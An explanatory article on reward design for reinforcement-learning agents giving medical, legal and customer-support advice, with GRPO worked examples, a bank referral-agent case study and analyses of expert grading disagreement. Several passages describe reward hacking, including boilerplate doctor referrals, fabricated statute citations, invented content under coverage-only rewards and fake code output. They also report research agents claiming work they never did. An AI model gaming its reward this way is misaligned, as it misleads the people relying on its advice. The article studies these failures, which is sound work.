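# Reward design and supervision for AI agents trained by reinforcement learning in medicine and law

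## Training by reward, and what medical and legal advice asks of it

In reinforcement learning, software makes an attempt at a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number, and an algorithm adjusts the software so that high-scoring kinds of attempt become more likely. Developers of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, use this method late in training. By then the model has learned to predict text from a very large collection of documents and has usually been trained to imitate good answers that people wrote.

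Training a model to imitate human reasoning has limits that matter in medicine and law. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model R1, argues that written human reasoning is hard to collect at scale, that a model confined to copying it cannot easily surpass its examples, and that people's written answers often leave out the steps of checking and reconsidering. A doctor's note or a lawyer's letter probably leaves out at least as much, since it gives a conclusion and a few reasons but seldom the alternatives the writer considered and rejected. Reinforcement learning can do without a record of the reasoning, but it needs a score for the result, so the difficulty shifts to producing that score.

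### One training step in numbers

The model in training is the **policy**: a rule that gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), based on the user's question and everything written so far. For an agent, meaning a model that can also search a database, question the user or fill in a form, the policy governs those choices too. The **reward** is the number that an answer, or a sequence of actions, receives during training. In the notation of Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a survey of the field, training looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward,

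$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $a_t$ is the token chosen at step $t$, $s_t$ is the text that precedes it and $H$ is the maximum length. Often the reward stays at zero until the answer is finished, and the sum then reduces to one number for the whole answer. That number leaves open which sentence earned it.

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or **GRPO**, is a common algorithm for turning such numbers into changes in the policy. Shao and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, proposed it as a cheaper alternative to an older method that trains a second model, about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the second model and compares answers with one another. For a single question it samples a group of $G$ answers from the policy, obtains a reward $r_i$ for each, and computes each answer's advantage:

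$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread.

For example, four answers might receive rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.5, and they differ from it by −0.3, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.3. The squared differences average 0.05, and the square root of that, the standard deviation, is about 0.224. Dividing each difference by 0.224 gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34.

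Every token in an answer inherits the advantage of the whole answer. The algorithm then changes the policy so as to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}},$$

where $\rho_i$ is the probability of answer $i$ under the changed policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. Answers with a positive advantage become more probable, and the others less so. Two brakes keep the change small. Once an answer's probability has moved by the fraction $\varepsilon$ in the direction that its advantage favours, further movement brings no gain. The term $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has drifted from an earlier copy of the model, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

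The advantages depend only on how the answers compare within their group. Rewards of 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 produce the same four advantages as the example above, so the best of four dangerous answers is reinforced as strongly as the best of four decent ones. Rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 also produce the same advantages, so if the grader's scores vary randomly by a hundredth, that noise can change the policy as much as a real difference in quality would. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, so small differences in reward produce small advantages.

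When all the answers in a group receive the same reward, there is nothing to compare, and the policy gets no signal from that question. For rewards of either 0 or 1, Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the strength of the update is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$ when $k$ of the $G$ answers are correct. With eight answers, the strength is 0.5 when four are correct, 0.33 when one is, and zero when all or none are. If the policy answers a question correctly 5% of the time, all eight answers will be wrong in about two groups out of three. Across 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight give no signal. Partial credit breaks many of these ties, which is one advantage of finer scores if the small differences reflect real differences in answer quality.

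### Why mathematics and code came first

GRPO does not specify how rewards are computed, but in mathematics and programming a simple program can compute them. For mathematics problems, Guo and colleagues required the policy to put its final answer in a set format, often inside a box, so that a rule could compare it with the known solution. For programming problems, they ran the policy's code against prepared test cases. A reward based on an exact check like these is called a **verifiable reward**. Guo and colleagues added a second reward, of equal weight, for putting the reasoning and the answer in their proper places. Trained with these rewards alone and no human examples of reasoning, the first version of their model improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

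The exact check also makes training at this scale possible. That run lasted 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, so the program scored more than five million answers. A panel of physicians could not grade that many replies to patients, or return its grades between one training step and the next.

Pan and colleagues point out that a model can pass even an exact check by reaching the right final answer through faulty steps, although they rate the risk that a policy will exploit such rewards as low. Parts of medicine and law also allow exact checks. A multiple-choice exam question has an answer key, and a program can verify the arithmetic of a drug dose or a filing date. Advice to a particular person contains parts that can be checked this way, but checking them is not enough to judge the advice as a whole.

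Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They were discussing how to measure whether AI can automate AI research, and they reported that expert reviewers had rejected the papers that leading agents produced. Welleck (October 2026) found something similar in *Into the Unknown*. Nine leading agents each wrote 15 follow-up papers in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry, and none of the 135 met all the conditions that the scientists had set. In 114 cases the paper failed an integrity check, most often because it claimed work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. Neither source tested medical or legal advice, but such advice also lacks an answer key, which is a reason to ask how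 well training can work without one.

### Two questions without an answer key

A parent writes late in the evening that their baby has a fever and asks what to do. A tenant quotes a lease clause requiring the tenant to pay for all repairs and asks whether it is enforceable.

Both questions are common, but neither can be answered without more information. The parent has not given the baby's age. Doctors want to assess a feverish baby promptly in the first three months of life, even if the baby looks fairly well, because a serious infection at that age may show few other signs. An eleven-month-old with the same temperature may need only fluids and watching, if the child is drinking and alert. The tenant has not named a country or state. Many legal systems stop a landlord from passing basic repairs on to a residential tenant, whatever the lease says, though the same clause might bind a commercial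 tenant such as a shopkeeper.

| What the answer must get right | The feverish infant | The lease clause |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | What counts as a fever, which medicines are safe at this age and in what dose | Which rule governs repairs, and what happens to a clause that conflicts with it |
| Missing information | Age in weeks or months, the reading and how the parent took it, feeding, breathing, alertness | The full wording, whether the property is a home, whether a dispute has already begun |
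| Urgency or deadline | Whether the baby needs care now, tomorrow, or only if something changes | Whether a notice or court date is already running |
| Place | The emergency number, nurse line or night clinic that this parent can reach | The country, the state or province, and sometimes the city |
| Clarity | Instructions that a tired and frightened person can follow | A next step that someone without legal training can take |
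| Limits of confidence | Nobody has examined the baby | A local court may read the clause differently, and other terms of the lease may matter |

Doing well on one row can make a reply do worse on another. If the baby is five weeks old and hard to wake, a careful list of questions delays the parent, who should first set out for a hospital. A survey of repair law in fifty states may be accurate throughout and still leave the tenant unable to find the one paragraph that applies. A correct answer can also harm the tenant, who may read that the clause is probably void, withhold rent, and then miss the deadline for answering an eviction notice. An exact check could confirm that the emergency number is right for the parent's country, but not whether the reply as a whole served the parent.

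### Scores from a judge

In place of an exact check, developers commonly use a **judge**, a language model that grades answers. The training judge supplies the reward, and researchers may bring in other judges for evaluation alone. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, a study from the data company Scale AI, compared several ways of instructing one. In the barest version the judge sees the question and the answer and gives a rating from 1 to 10. In another it also sees a **reference answer**, which an expert has written or approved, and rates the new answer by comparison. (Some of the reference answers in their study came from stronger language models.)

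They also gave the judge a **rubric**, a list of weighted criteria written for one particular question. For the infant, one criterion might be that the reply asks the baby's age or makes its advice depend on it. A second, more heavily weighted, might be that it tells the parent of a very young baby to seek care at once, and a third that it avoids recommending aspirin, which doctors advise against for feverish children. The judge can decide whether the answer meets each criterion, and an aggregation rule combines those verdicts into one reward. Gunjal and colleagues note that a verifiable reward is the special case of a rubric with a single criterion, a match with the known answer. The parent's question differs from a mathematics problem because somebody has to choose the criteria and their weights, and a fallible judge has to decide whether the answer meets them.

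A developer can instead train a separate model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Guo and colleagues did this for general requests that no program could check. They trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, with an earlier DeepSeek model choosing the better answer in each pair. They trained another for safety on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. They did not use such models for mathematics and code, because they had seen policies exploit reward models in long training runs.

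### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

All of these scores are **proxy rewards**, measurable scores used in training in place of the quality that is wanted. The parent needs advice that leads to the right care for the baby, but the training process has only a judge's score. Rubrics make the proxy more detailed and easier to inspect, but Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that rubric-based rewards "remain proxy objectives". To measure the gap between reward and quality, they used one judge to supply the reward and had three stronger models grade the same answers against the same rubrics, for evaluation only. With a weak training judge, much of the apparent improvement did not appear in the stronger models' grades.

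**Reward hacking** means raising the proxy reward while the quality it stands for stays the same or falls. It requires no intent to cheat. The policy produces varied answers, some of which score well for a bad reason, and GRPO makes those more probable just as it does the good ones. The problem tends to grow with training, because each update moves the policy further towards whatever the scoring procedure overrates. Pan and colleagues cite a 2023 simulation in which optimizing a learned proxy too far lowered the true reward. In the second reinforcement learning stage for R1, Guo and colleagues used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because they had found that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking. They named writing as a task for which a dependable reward is hard to build, and left large-scale training on such tasks as an open problem.

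The two questions show how this could happen in advice. If the rubric for the infant question gives credit for telling the parent to contact a doctor, a policy can earn that credit by adding the sentence to every reply, even one about a cheerful two-year-old with a mild temperature. Parents who see it every time have less reason to heed it when it matters. If the rubric for the tenant question gives credit for citing a statute, and the judge checks only that there is a citation, a statute from the wrong state or one that does not exist earns the same reward as the right one.

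## Customer support: learning from operators' replies

Customer support also consists of open-ended conversations with people who leave out details, but a company writes most of the rules and keeps records of what it did. A shop's database shows whether a parcel arrived and whether the customer can still return it. Developers can therefore check the result of some support tasks exactly, however the conversation went. When the customer only needs a correct answer, developers have to judge text, as in medicine and law, but they have better sources to judge it against.

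### Checking the final state of a database

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a widely used test around such an exact check. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has tools for reading and changing a database of orders or flights, along with the company's written rules. When the conversation ends, a program computes

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}},$$

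where $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the database matches the expected final state and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain the required information. Otherwise each is 0. A developer could use the same number as a verifiable reward in training.

The check works only if a task has one right outcome. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair, but the shop allows only one of the two operations. Yao and colleagues therefore instructed the simulated customer to prefer whichever saves more money. They also ran each retail task more than 40 times and examined those with low success rates to find remaining ambiguities. They named medicine, tax and law as harder areas for future tests, but few questions in those areas would have a single acceptable outcome.

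The check can go wrong even in customer support. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, because some tasks require the agent to refuse a request and leave the database unchanged. A later version of the test made the opposite error when it failed Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 on a flight-booking task after the model found a loophole in the rules that served the customer better than the expected solution. According to *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the benchmark, the revised original still contains unsolvable tasks and tasks without one fixed answer.

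A larger rulebook makes the agent's work harder, though the check stays the same. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a simulated bank with 698 documents, and the best model completed 25.5% of the tasks. Even when models received the necessary documents directly, the best result was only 39.7%. By early December 2026, the best score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent run of this test, had reached 51.3%.

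### Operators as better-informed teachers

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that the company T-Tech trained to answer questions about a bank's referral programme, in which customers earn bonuses for inviting friends. The agent can answer, ask a question, hand the conversation to a human operator, or leave the referral topic. It has seven tools, which can read customer records and company rules but can't change anything. Since the database never changes, its final state can't be used to judge the quality of a reply.

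Past replies from human operators are the obvious source of reference answers. Stoianov and colleagues split 2,760 of them into 8,680 **claims**, single factual statements that a checker can examine separately. An AI checker named Walker checked each claim against the documents and records that the agent could reach, and found full support for 74.8%. Because one reply usually contains several claims, only 54.8% of replies were free of unresolved claims and questions. About half of the unsupported claims concerned customer data that was missing or incomplete in the agent's tools, and the rest concerned general rules or service procedures that the documents did not cover.

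Few of these claims looked like operator mistakes, which affected at most about 5% of the examples the researchers inspected. Walker's figure is also somewhat high, because its developers preferred false alarms to missed gaps. In a test on 100 examples, 66% of the gaps Walker reported were real, and it found 90% of the real ones. If those rates held for the full set, about 1,600 claims lacked support, which is closer to a fifth than a quarter.

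Imitating such replies can produce wrong answers even if every operator was right. Suppose three customers ask when their bonus will arrive. The operators check a record that the agent cannot open and answer three days, eight days and fourteen days. The conversations look alike to the agent, so if it imitates the operators perfectly, it gives each answer a third of the time and is wrong two times in three. It also sounds as certain as they did, because none of them had any reason to write that the date was unavailable.

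Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, illustrate the general problem with a row of squares, where a learner starts in the middle and the goal is at one end. The teacher sees the goal and walks straight to it, but the learner sees only the squares next to its own. Half the demonstrations go left and half go right, so the learner ends up choosing a direction at random. It would do better to walk to one end and turn back if the goal was not there, but the teacher never demonstrates this because it never has to search. For a support agent, searching means looking up a record, asking the customer or handing over to an operator.

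*Better than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2024) describes a trade-off for language-model agents. A teacher with more information hidden from the learner performs better, but the learner can reproduce less of what the teacher does. The method keeps the teacher's actions close to those that a teacher without the extra information would choose.

Medical documents have the same gap. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) note in *VeriFact* that doctors summarizing hospital stays could draw on bedside conversations and notes from other units, which were missing from the records given to a model doing the same job. In *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (2022), relatively few doctor-written summaries contained only facts found in the available notes. People can remove such unsupported facts by hand. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality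 Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) had two senior medical students mark the unsupported facts in 100 doctor-written summaries, then trained Llama 2 on corrected versions. The model's unsupported or wrong statements fell from 2.60 to 1.55 per summary, and it omitted about as many key facts as before.

Stoianov and colleagues tried a similar repair with less success. They had a model rewrite the operators' replies using only supported claims, then trained an agent to imitate the results. That agent addressed the customer's need in 55.2% of test conversations. Another agent, trained to imitate complete, filtered runs by the stronger model GPT-5.5, did so in 80.4%. Removing unsupported details may do more harm in customer support than in patient summaries, since a reply about a late bonus is of little use without the date.

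The researchers found the claims more useful individually. Walker could not find a source for an operator's statement that a status updates within 96 hours, so an editor added that rule to the documents. Claims that had support became targets for the reward.

### The reward, step by step

The policy was Qwen3.6-27B, a model the company could run on its own machines. It was trained on 4,270 past conversations, with saved customer data in place of live records. The model made eight attempts at each conversation, and GPT-5.5 judged them during training.

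The judge first estimated precision, $p$: how well the agent's retrieved evidence supports the factual claims in its answer. This measures **grounding**, support in sources the agent could consult, and a true statement without such support lowers it. The judge then estimated coverage, $c$: how much of the operator's supported content the answer includes. The core of the reward combines them as

$$p(0.3 + 0.7c).$$

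A fully grounded answer receives a reward of 0.3 even if it contains none of the operator's supported claims. The reward is zero if the answer has no grounding, however much of the operator's reply it reproduces.

An earlier version used the harmonic mean, $F_1 = 2pc/(p+c)$, which weights precision and coverage equally. Under the core, a cautious answer with $p=0.9$ and $c=0.5$ scores 0.585, and a fuller but less grounded one with $p=0.6$ and $c=1$ scores 0.60. Under $F_1$ they score 0.64 and 0.75, so the less grounded answer's lead grows from 0.015 to about 0.11.

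The size of that difference matters because Stoianov and colleagues used the variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In a group of only these two answers, the fuller one would have an advantage of about 0.054 under $F_1$ and 0.0075 under the core. Ordinary GRPO would give it an advantage of 1 in both cases. The core also rewards better grounding more than $F_1$ does when an answer covers little. At $c=0.2$, raising $p$ from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.044 to the core but only 0.007 to $F_1$.

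With the remaining parts, the full reward is

$$R = \min\big(1,\ p(0.3+0.7c) + 0.2pq\big)\; w_{\text{rule}}\; w_{\text{traj}}.$$

In conversations where the agent needed the documents, $q$ is the share of relevant sections that it opened. Without this bonus, early policies almost stopped consulting the documents. If the agent opened every relevant section in both examples, the bonus adds 0.18 to the cautious answer and 0.12 to the fuller one. The totals become 0.765 and 0.72, so the cautious answer, which is better grounded, now scores higher. Doubling the bonus's weight in the $F_1$ version raised the share of faulty answers from 26.7% to 30.7%. Stoianov and colleagues suspect that the policy could then reach the maximum reward with weaker answers.

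The factor $w_{\text{rule}}$ falls from 1 to 0.4 as violations become more serious. It covers faults that grounding misses. For example, telling an invited friend the inviter's bonus may be accurate but breaks a disclosure rule. Support-quality assessors commented on 674 answers, and the researchers turned recurring complaints into 14 yes-or-no checks. They kept the ten checks that flagged more than 5% of the agent's replies and flagged the agent's replies clearly more often than they flagged operators' replies. The other factor, $w_{\text{traj}}$, penalizes very long or malformed runs.

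An answer that misses the customer's need cannot get full coverage, even if it repeats the operator's facts. An honest refusal of a request the agent cannot answer gets at least half coverage.

### Better grounding, fewer needs addressed

Stoianov and colleagues compared the rewards on 500 conversations that the old bot had failed to finish. A GPT-5.5 judge flagged any of the agent's answers that contained an unsupported statement, distorted the evidence or broke a rule. A second judge decided whether the answer addressed the customer's need.

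| Training | Answers flagged | Need addressed | Replied with an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| Imitation of GPT-5.5 | 13.6% | 80.4% | 60.2% |
| Precision only | 24.8% | 61.8% | 77.6% |
| Coverage of supported claims only | 76.7% | 86.8% | 81.2% |
| $F_1$, all operator claims | 39.1% | 72.6% | 81.2% |
| $F_1$, supported claims | 32.5% | 68.3% | 81.2% |
| $F_1$, bonus and general rule penalty | 17.2% | 59.1% | 79.8% |
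| New core, bonus and general rule penalty | 12.3% | 60.5% | 78.2% |
| Final reward | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

Rewarding coverage alone let the policy add made-up content, and rewarding precision alone encouraged short or evasive answers. Most of the last improvement came from replacing the general rule penalty with the assessors' checks and a separate penalty for missing the customer's need. The experiment does not show which checks mattered.

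The final agent still addressed the customer's need less often than the untrained model. Part of that drop may be harmless, because the second judge did not check factual accuracy and could approve a confident but made-up answer on the right subject. But the agent that imitated GPT-5.5 also addressed the need more often than the final agent, with far fewer flagged answers than the untrained model, so the drop probably includes some real loss of helpfulness.

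Using GPT-5.5 both to train and to test the policy could have inflated the result. Three other judge models also ranked the final agent above the imitator, though their error rates differed widely. Human assessors, who did not know which agent had written an answer, found unsupported claims in 0.6% of the final agent's answers and 5.0% of the imitator's. Better search would not have removed many of the remaining errors. When the researchers supplied the right document sections directly, the share of flagged answers fell only from 8.3% to 8.2%. A typical mistake would be to retrieve the rule that a status updates within 96 hours and then promise the bonus in that time.

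### The test with customers

For eight days, T-Tech randomly assigned customers to the new agent or to the old bot, which followed a scripted tree of questions and prepared replies. Each handled about 17,500 conversations. With the agent, 80.8% of conversations closed without an operator, compared with 63.3% with the bot, and operators spent 30.4% less time per customer. A conversation can also close because the customer gave up, but fewer customers came back within 48 hours with the agent (28.9%) than with the bot (34.1%). Customer ratings were slightly lower with the agent, but the difference could be due to chance.

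The gain comes from the whole system, including the improved documents, the tools and the freedom to choose among them. In an earlier nine-day trial, GPT-5.5 without special training closed 85.2% of conversations in the same set-up. The final agent closed 84.4% and the imitator 82.2%. Reinforcement learning therefore brought a smaller in-house model close to GPT-5.5, but most of the improvement over the old bot did not depend on reinforcement learning.

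Its clearer benefit was fewer serious errors. Assessors reviewed 800 conversations per trained agent in the trial and found critical errors in 0.9% of the final agent's and 3.1% of the imitator's. After the larger test, they found critical errors in 0.7% of 722 reviewed segments, under the company's limit of 5%. Lesser faults were more common. In the weeks after launch, reviewers recorded at least one consultation error in 12.07% of 13,615 consultations.

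The same trial included an agent whose reward favoured the structure and tone of good operator replies. Compared with the final agent, it won 74.2% of the decided comparisons on how well an answer fitted a template, and it scored slightly higher on addressing the customer's need. With real customers, it closed only 78.6% of conversations, and it reduced operator time by 11.0%, against 28.6% for the final agent. The judge's preferences agreed reasonably well with human annotators', so a poor judge is unlikely to explain this mismatch. Resemblance to a good reply was a weak proxy for solving the problem. However, a larger share of this agent's answers were flagged and it had a different reward core, so style may not account for the whole difference.

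### What changes in medicine and law

T-Tech could write down nearly everything its agent needed. The rules filled twelve files of about 47,000 tokens in total, and an editor who found a gap could ask the responsible team for the answer. No one can write down all of medicine this way, because guidelines vary between countries, do not fit every patient, and leave open choices on which experts disagree. Law has official texts, but courts in different places may read them differently, and a new ruling can change the answer. Checking claims is therefore harder in medicine and law, where the sources are open-ended and can conflict.

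Records are also less dependable in medicine and law. T-Tech could replay a conversation with the same customer data that a live agent would have seen. When Chung and colleagues asked clinicians to check individual claims from doctor-written summaries against patients' notes, the clinicians agreed 73.3% of the time. The parent of the feverish baby has no record to share and can only describe what they see. A lawyer reviewing a contract may have the whole text, but a dispute over repairs can depend on a phone call or on letters the landlord holds.

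A support agent that cannot help a customer can transfer them to a person. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that from 1 January businesses in California must try to connect chatbot customers to a person within 15 minutes or call them back. A parent with a medical question may reach a nurse line at night, but a tenant who is told to consult a lawyer and cannot afford one may get no further help.

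Slow feedback is an even greater obstacle in medicine and law. T-Tech learned in nine days that its agent with the better style was the worse choice, but a missed cancer may stay hidden for months, and a court case can take years. A patient's failure to return is also hard to interpret, because the patient may have recovered, gone elsewhere or become too ill to write. A developer in either field might therefore have to choose between agents using only offline scores. At T-Tech, the offline scores for style and for addressing the customer's need were higher for the worse agent.

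A 5% limit on critical errors is tolerable in customer support because most mistakes about a bonus can be put right with an apology or a payment. An overdose or a missed court deadline may be irreversible, so medicine and law would need a much lower limit, which would be hard to verify. To be 95% confident that an error occurs in fewer than one conversation in 10,000, reviewers would have to examine about 30,000 randomly chosen conversations without finding one.

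Some tasks in medicine and law still resemble customer support. Booking an appointment, checking the status of a prescription or finding out whether an insurance plan covers a treatment depends mostly on fixed rules and records. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) includes 70 telehealth tasks that use the same format of rules and tools as its airline and retail tasks. Reviewers had to correct 101 of its 580 tasks before use, so even checks based on fixed rules need careful preparation.

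Work on a closed set of documents is also similar to T-Tech's case. Artificial Analysis runs a legal benchmark of 120 tasks that gives no credit for work containing a material statement that contradicts the source documents or is missing from them. A similar check could confirm that a letter for the tenant quotes the lease and gives dates correctly, but it could not determine whether the tenant should withhold rent.

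## Where experts disagree about a good answer

Two competent housing lawyers could agree on every fact in the tenant's case and still disagree about whether the tenant should withhold rent. The reward for such advice has to come from experts, either directly or through an automated judge that developers have compared with them, so the experts' disagreements carry over into training.

### How physicians graded HealthBench

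OpenAI published HealthBench in 2025 to test how well models answer health questions. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation, weighted from −10 to +10, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 checks which ones a reply meets. HealthBench also has 34 consensus criteria, general requirements that at least two physicians validated for each conversation where they are used.

To test the judge, OpenAI had physicians do the same task, reading a conversation, a reply and one consensus criterion, then marking the criterion as met or not met. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the resulting 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, each a combination of a conversation, a reply and a criterion.

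The physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. If they had marked "met" at random, at the same 77% rate, they would have split on about 35%. Since 94.1% of cases had only two graders, a split usually means there is no majority. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written health summaries, rechecked 3,000 of the gradings and reports a macro-F1 of 0.681 between physicians, close to the 0.707 between GPT-4.1 and physicians. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives "met" and "not met" verdicts equal weight.

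These figures describe how physicians apply a criterion that others have already agreed on. Physicians who wrote their own criteria might disagree more.

### What explains the verdicts

Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in physicians' general strictness explain 2.4% of the variation in the verdicts. A typical physician's rate of "met" verdicts lies about 7 percentage points from the average. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the split rate by only 0.06 points, so finding and retraining harsh graders would achieve little.

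Replies meet some criteria much more often than others, so which criterion is being graded explains 15.8% of the variation in whether a reply meets it. But it explains only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether physicians disagree, so the criteria that replies rarely meet are not necessarily the ones physicians disagree about.

The remaining 81.8% of the variance depends on the particular case. Borgohain and Mariathas treat all of it as noise in the physicians' judgment, which probably overstates the disagreement. Their statistical model has no separate term for the quality of a reply, so this share also includes differences that every physician would recognize, such as whether a reply asks the baby's age. With two graders per case, the variance within cases is half the split rate, or about 0.11, out of a total variance of 0.18. By this rough estimate, disagreement makes up nearly three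 quarters of the 81.8%, and differences between replies that physicians agree on make up the rest.

Physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad replies and split on those in between. Part of that pattern follows automatically, because the researchers measured quality from the same votes. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with two independent groups of physicians, found something similar. Its disputed replies were often plausible but left emergency thresholds, limits on medication or follow-up plans implicit. In HealthBench, physicians split most often on seeking context (30.0%) and emergency referrals (25.8%), both of which matter in the feverish infant's case.

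Some of the disagreement may arise because individual experts are inconsistent. HealthBench's data can't test this, since no physician graded the same case twice. But Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reread breast biopsies with abnormal cells agreed with their own earlier reading only 53% of the time.

### Missing context and medical uncertainty

In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled 711 of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained.

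| Kind of uncertainty | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

The odds of a split are the share of cases with a split divided by the share without one. They are 0.39 when context is missing and 0.15 when nothing is uncertain, which gives an odds ratio of 2.55. For genuine medical uncertainty the odds ratio is 1.01, so the odds are practically the same as when nothing is uncertain.

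One likely explanation is that physicians make different assumptions about missing information. If the parent does not give the baby's age, one physician may assume a newborn and fail a reply that recommends fluids and watching, while another assumes a toddler and passes it. When the evidence for a treatment is weak, however, both may know this and agree that a good reply should mention it. They could still choose different treatments for their own patients, but grading the replies did not require them to choose one.

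### What lawyers asked for

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), built at Scale AI, is a similar test for law and finance. It has 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria, compared with HealthBench's 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria. The legal part has 500 tasks and 9,092 criteria. Its contributors all held law degrees and wrote questions based on their own work or on what clients ask. In 47% of the legal questions, the person asking is a non-expert.

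For each question, the expert wrote 10 to 30 criteria, placed each one on a six-level scale from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then chose its exact weight. A second expert reviewed and edited the work, and software checked that the criteria were objective and self-contained.

Independent experts later judged 93.9% of the criteria to be accurate, relevant and well constructed, but approving a finished list does not show that they would have written the same one. Agreement was weaker when pairs of experts graded AI replies to 101 tasks, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.589 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Macro-F1 was 0.813, well above the HealthBench figure, perhaps because the criteria had to be ones that most readers would apply alike. The published figures do not separate law from finance. Grading in smaller units may also improve agreement. In *LeMAJ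 (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), agreement between legal reviewers on correctness improved by 11% when they scored an answer point by point.

The lawyers wanted much more than a correct conclusion. Their criteria fall into eight categories:

- legal accuracy
- application of the law to the facts
- procedural correctness, including deadlines
- handling of uncertainty
- practical utility
- disclosure of risks and ethical limits
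- additional relevant points, such as exceptions and defences
- following the user's instructions

A reply that correctly says the repair clause in a tenant's lease is void could lose credit for omitting the deadline to answer an eviction notice, or for not asking whether the landlord has sent one.

### Strategy, jurisdiction and error

One lawyer might advise the tenant to write to the landlord first, and another to complain to the housing authority at once. Both may be right, since the choice depends on whether the tenant cares more about speed or about good relations. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) describes the same situation in medicine, where different values can lead to different but equally defensible decisions. A reward should give credit for either course, or for a reply that explains both.

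Two lawyers may also disagree because the question doesn't specify a country and they have different ones in mind. Naming the jurisdiction can resolve this, which is partly why Akyürek and colleagues encouraged their experts to hint at it. But if a lawyer has overlooked a change in the statute, the advice is wrong and should not be rewarded as a minority view.

A split vote looks the same in all these situations. To tell them apart, developers need the experts' reasons as well as their verdicts.

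### What disagreement does to a reward

Suppose that a grader, at random, rejects 20% of good replies and accepts 20% of bad ones. Good replies then earn 0.8 on average and bad ones 0.2. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, give the general rule. Random errors shrink the average difference between good and bad answers from 1 to

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-,$$

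where $\rho^+$ is the share of bad answers that the grader accepts and $\rho^-$ the share of good answers that it rejects. In the example $J$ is 0.6. Single rewards are often wrong, but over thousands of replies the errors partly cancel, and the policy still moves in the right direction, only more slowly. At $J = 0$ it learns nothing, and below zero it learns the opposite of what the developer wants.

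Random errors in rewards harm some models more than others. In one experiment in the review, a model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Another model collapsed when they reversed 30%.

Collecting more gradings does not remove a preference that most graders share. If most physicians give extra credit to any reply that mentions seeing a doctor, the average grade will still include that extra credit after more physicians like them are added. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) shows an extreme case in small models trained on decimal sums. Random errors by the checker only delayed learning. But when the checker accepted every answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write Python-like code with made-up results, and their accuracy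 fell almost to zero.

Developers often reduce random error by taking a majority vote. If three graders each err 20% of the time, independently, their majority errs only about 10% of the time. But when a minority of experts holds a legitimate view, majority voting penalises their answer, and does so more reliably as the panel grows. If 60% of all experts favour one course and 40% another, a random panel of three sides with the larger group 65% of the time, and a panel of 101 does so 98% of the time.

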